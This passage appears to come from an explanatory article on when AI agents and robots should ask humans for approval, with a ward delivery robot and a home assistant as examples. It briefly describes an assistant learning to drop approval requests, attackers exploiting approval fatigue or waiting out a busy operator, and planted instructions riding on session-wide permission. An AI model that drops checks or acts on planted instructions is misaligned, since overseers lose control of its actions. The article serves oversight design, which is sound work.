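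Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish. An assistant that learned to stop asking for approvals its owner always gives might therefore remove a check just when the owner had stopped reading the requests. An attacker could exploit the same habit by triggering a series of harmless requests before a harmful one.

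Employers can counter some of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating staff between tasks, training them to recognise fluent but wrong output, and having them regularly do the work without AI so they keep the skill to judge it. It also recommends that nobody approve an action they benefit from. On a ward, the nurse waiting for the medicine has a strong reason to approve any change that brings it sooner. But at night she may be the only person available, and requiring a second approver could delay every delivery.

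### Which actions deserve a request

If human attention is limited, the designer has to decide what people should approve. Suppose a robot makes 40 deliveries a day, each with six steps. Approving every step would take 240 requests a day. Requiring a signed mission for each delivery instead would reduce that to 40, and staff would have had to give those orders anyway. If the robot then asks only when something forces it outside its mission, there might be two or three more requests.

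The most important properties of an action are whether anyone can undo it and whether an authorised person has already permitted it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stating in the request whether the action can be undone, because actions of the same type can differ greatly in how easily people can reverse them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Already authorised? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
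| The robot steers around a trolley | Yes | Yes | No request |
| The robot stops after a shouted warning | Usually | Yes, anyone may stop it | No request, but tell the operator |
| The robot starts again after that warning | No, if it hits somebody | No | An authorised person checks the area and restarts it |
| The robot changes its destination because of a notice | Only until the handover | No | Ask the operator |
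| The assistant drafts a reply to the plumber | Yes | Yes | No request |
| The assistant moves old newsletters to the bin | Yes, for some time | Perhaps | One request for the whole batch |
| The assistant sends bank details to a new address | No | No | Ask, and show the address and the details |

An approval request can offer more than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Amazon's system for building agents, which can ask for simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details. The second option would let the nurse reject Station 103 and choose Station 102. Some coding agents also let the user grant permission for one action or for the rest of the session. Session-wide permission saves time, but like a broad mission, it also covers any later actions prompted by a planted instruction.

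Rules that users write in advance could reduce the number of requests further. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets out an experiment that compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. It also cites a survey of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeated requests and automated decisions they couldn't inspect. A rule such as "Never send bank details to a new address" is easy to write and rarely wrong, but other rules may not fit the situation in which the machine later applies them. "Only accept changes of destination from ward staff" sounds sensible, but during an evacuation it could make a robot refuse a firefighter's order to move out of the way.

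The designer also has to decide what the machine does when nobody answers a request for approval. For most actions, it should treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker could get an action approved by waiting until the operator is busy. For stopping, it should treat silence as approval. If a robot hears a warning and can't reach anyone to confirm it, it should stay where it is, if that is safe, and keep calling for someone who can check.
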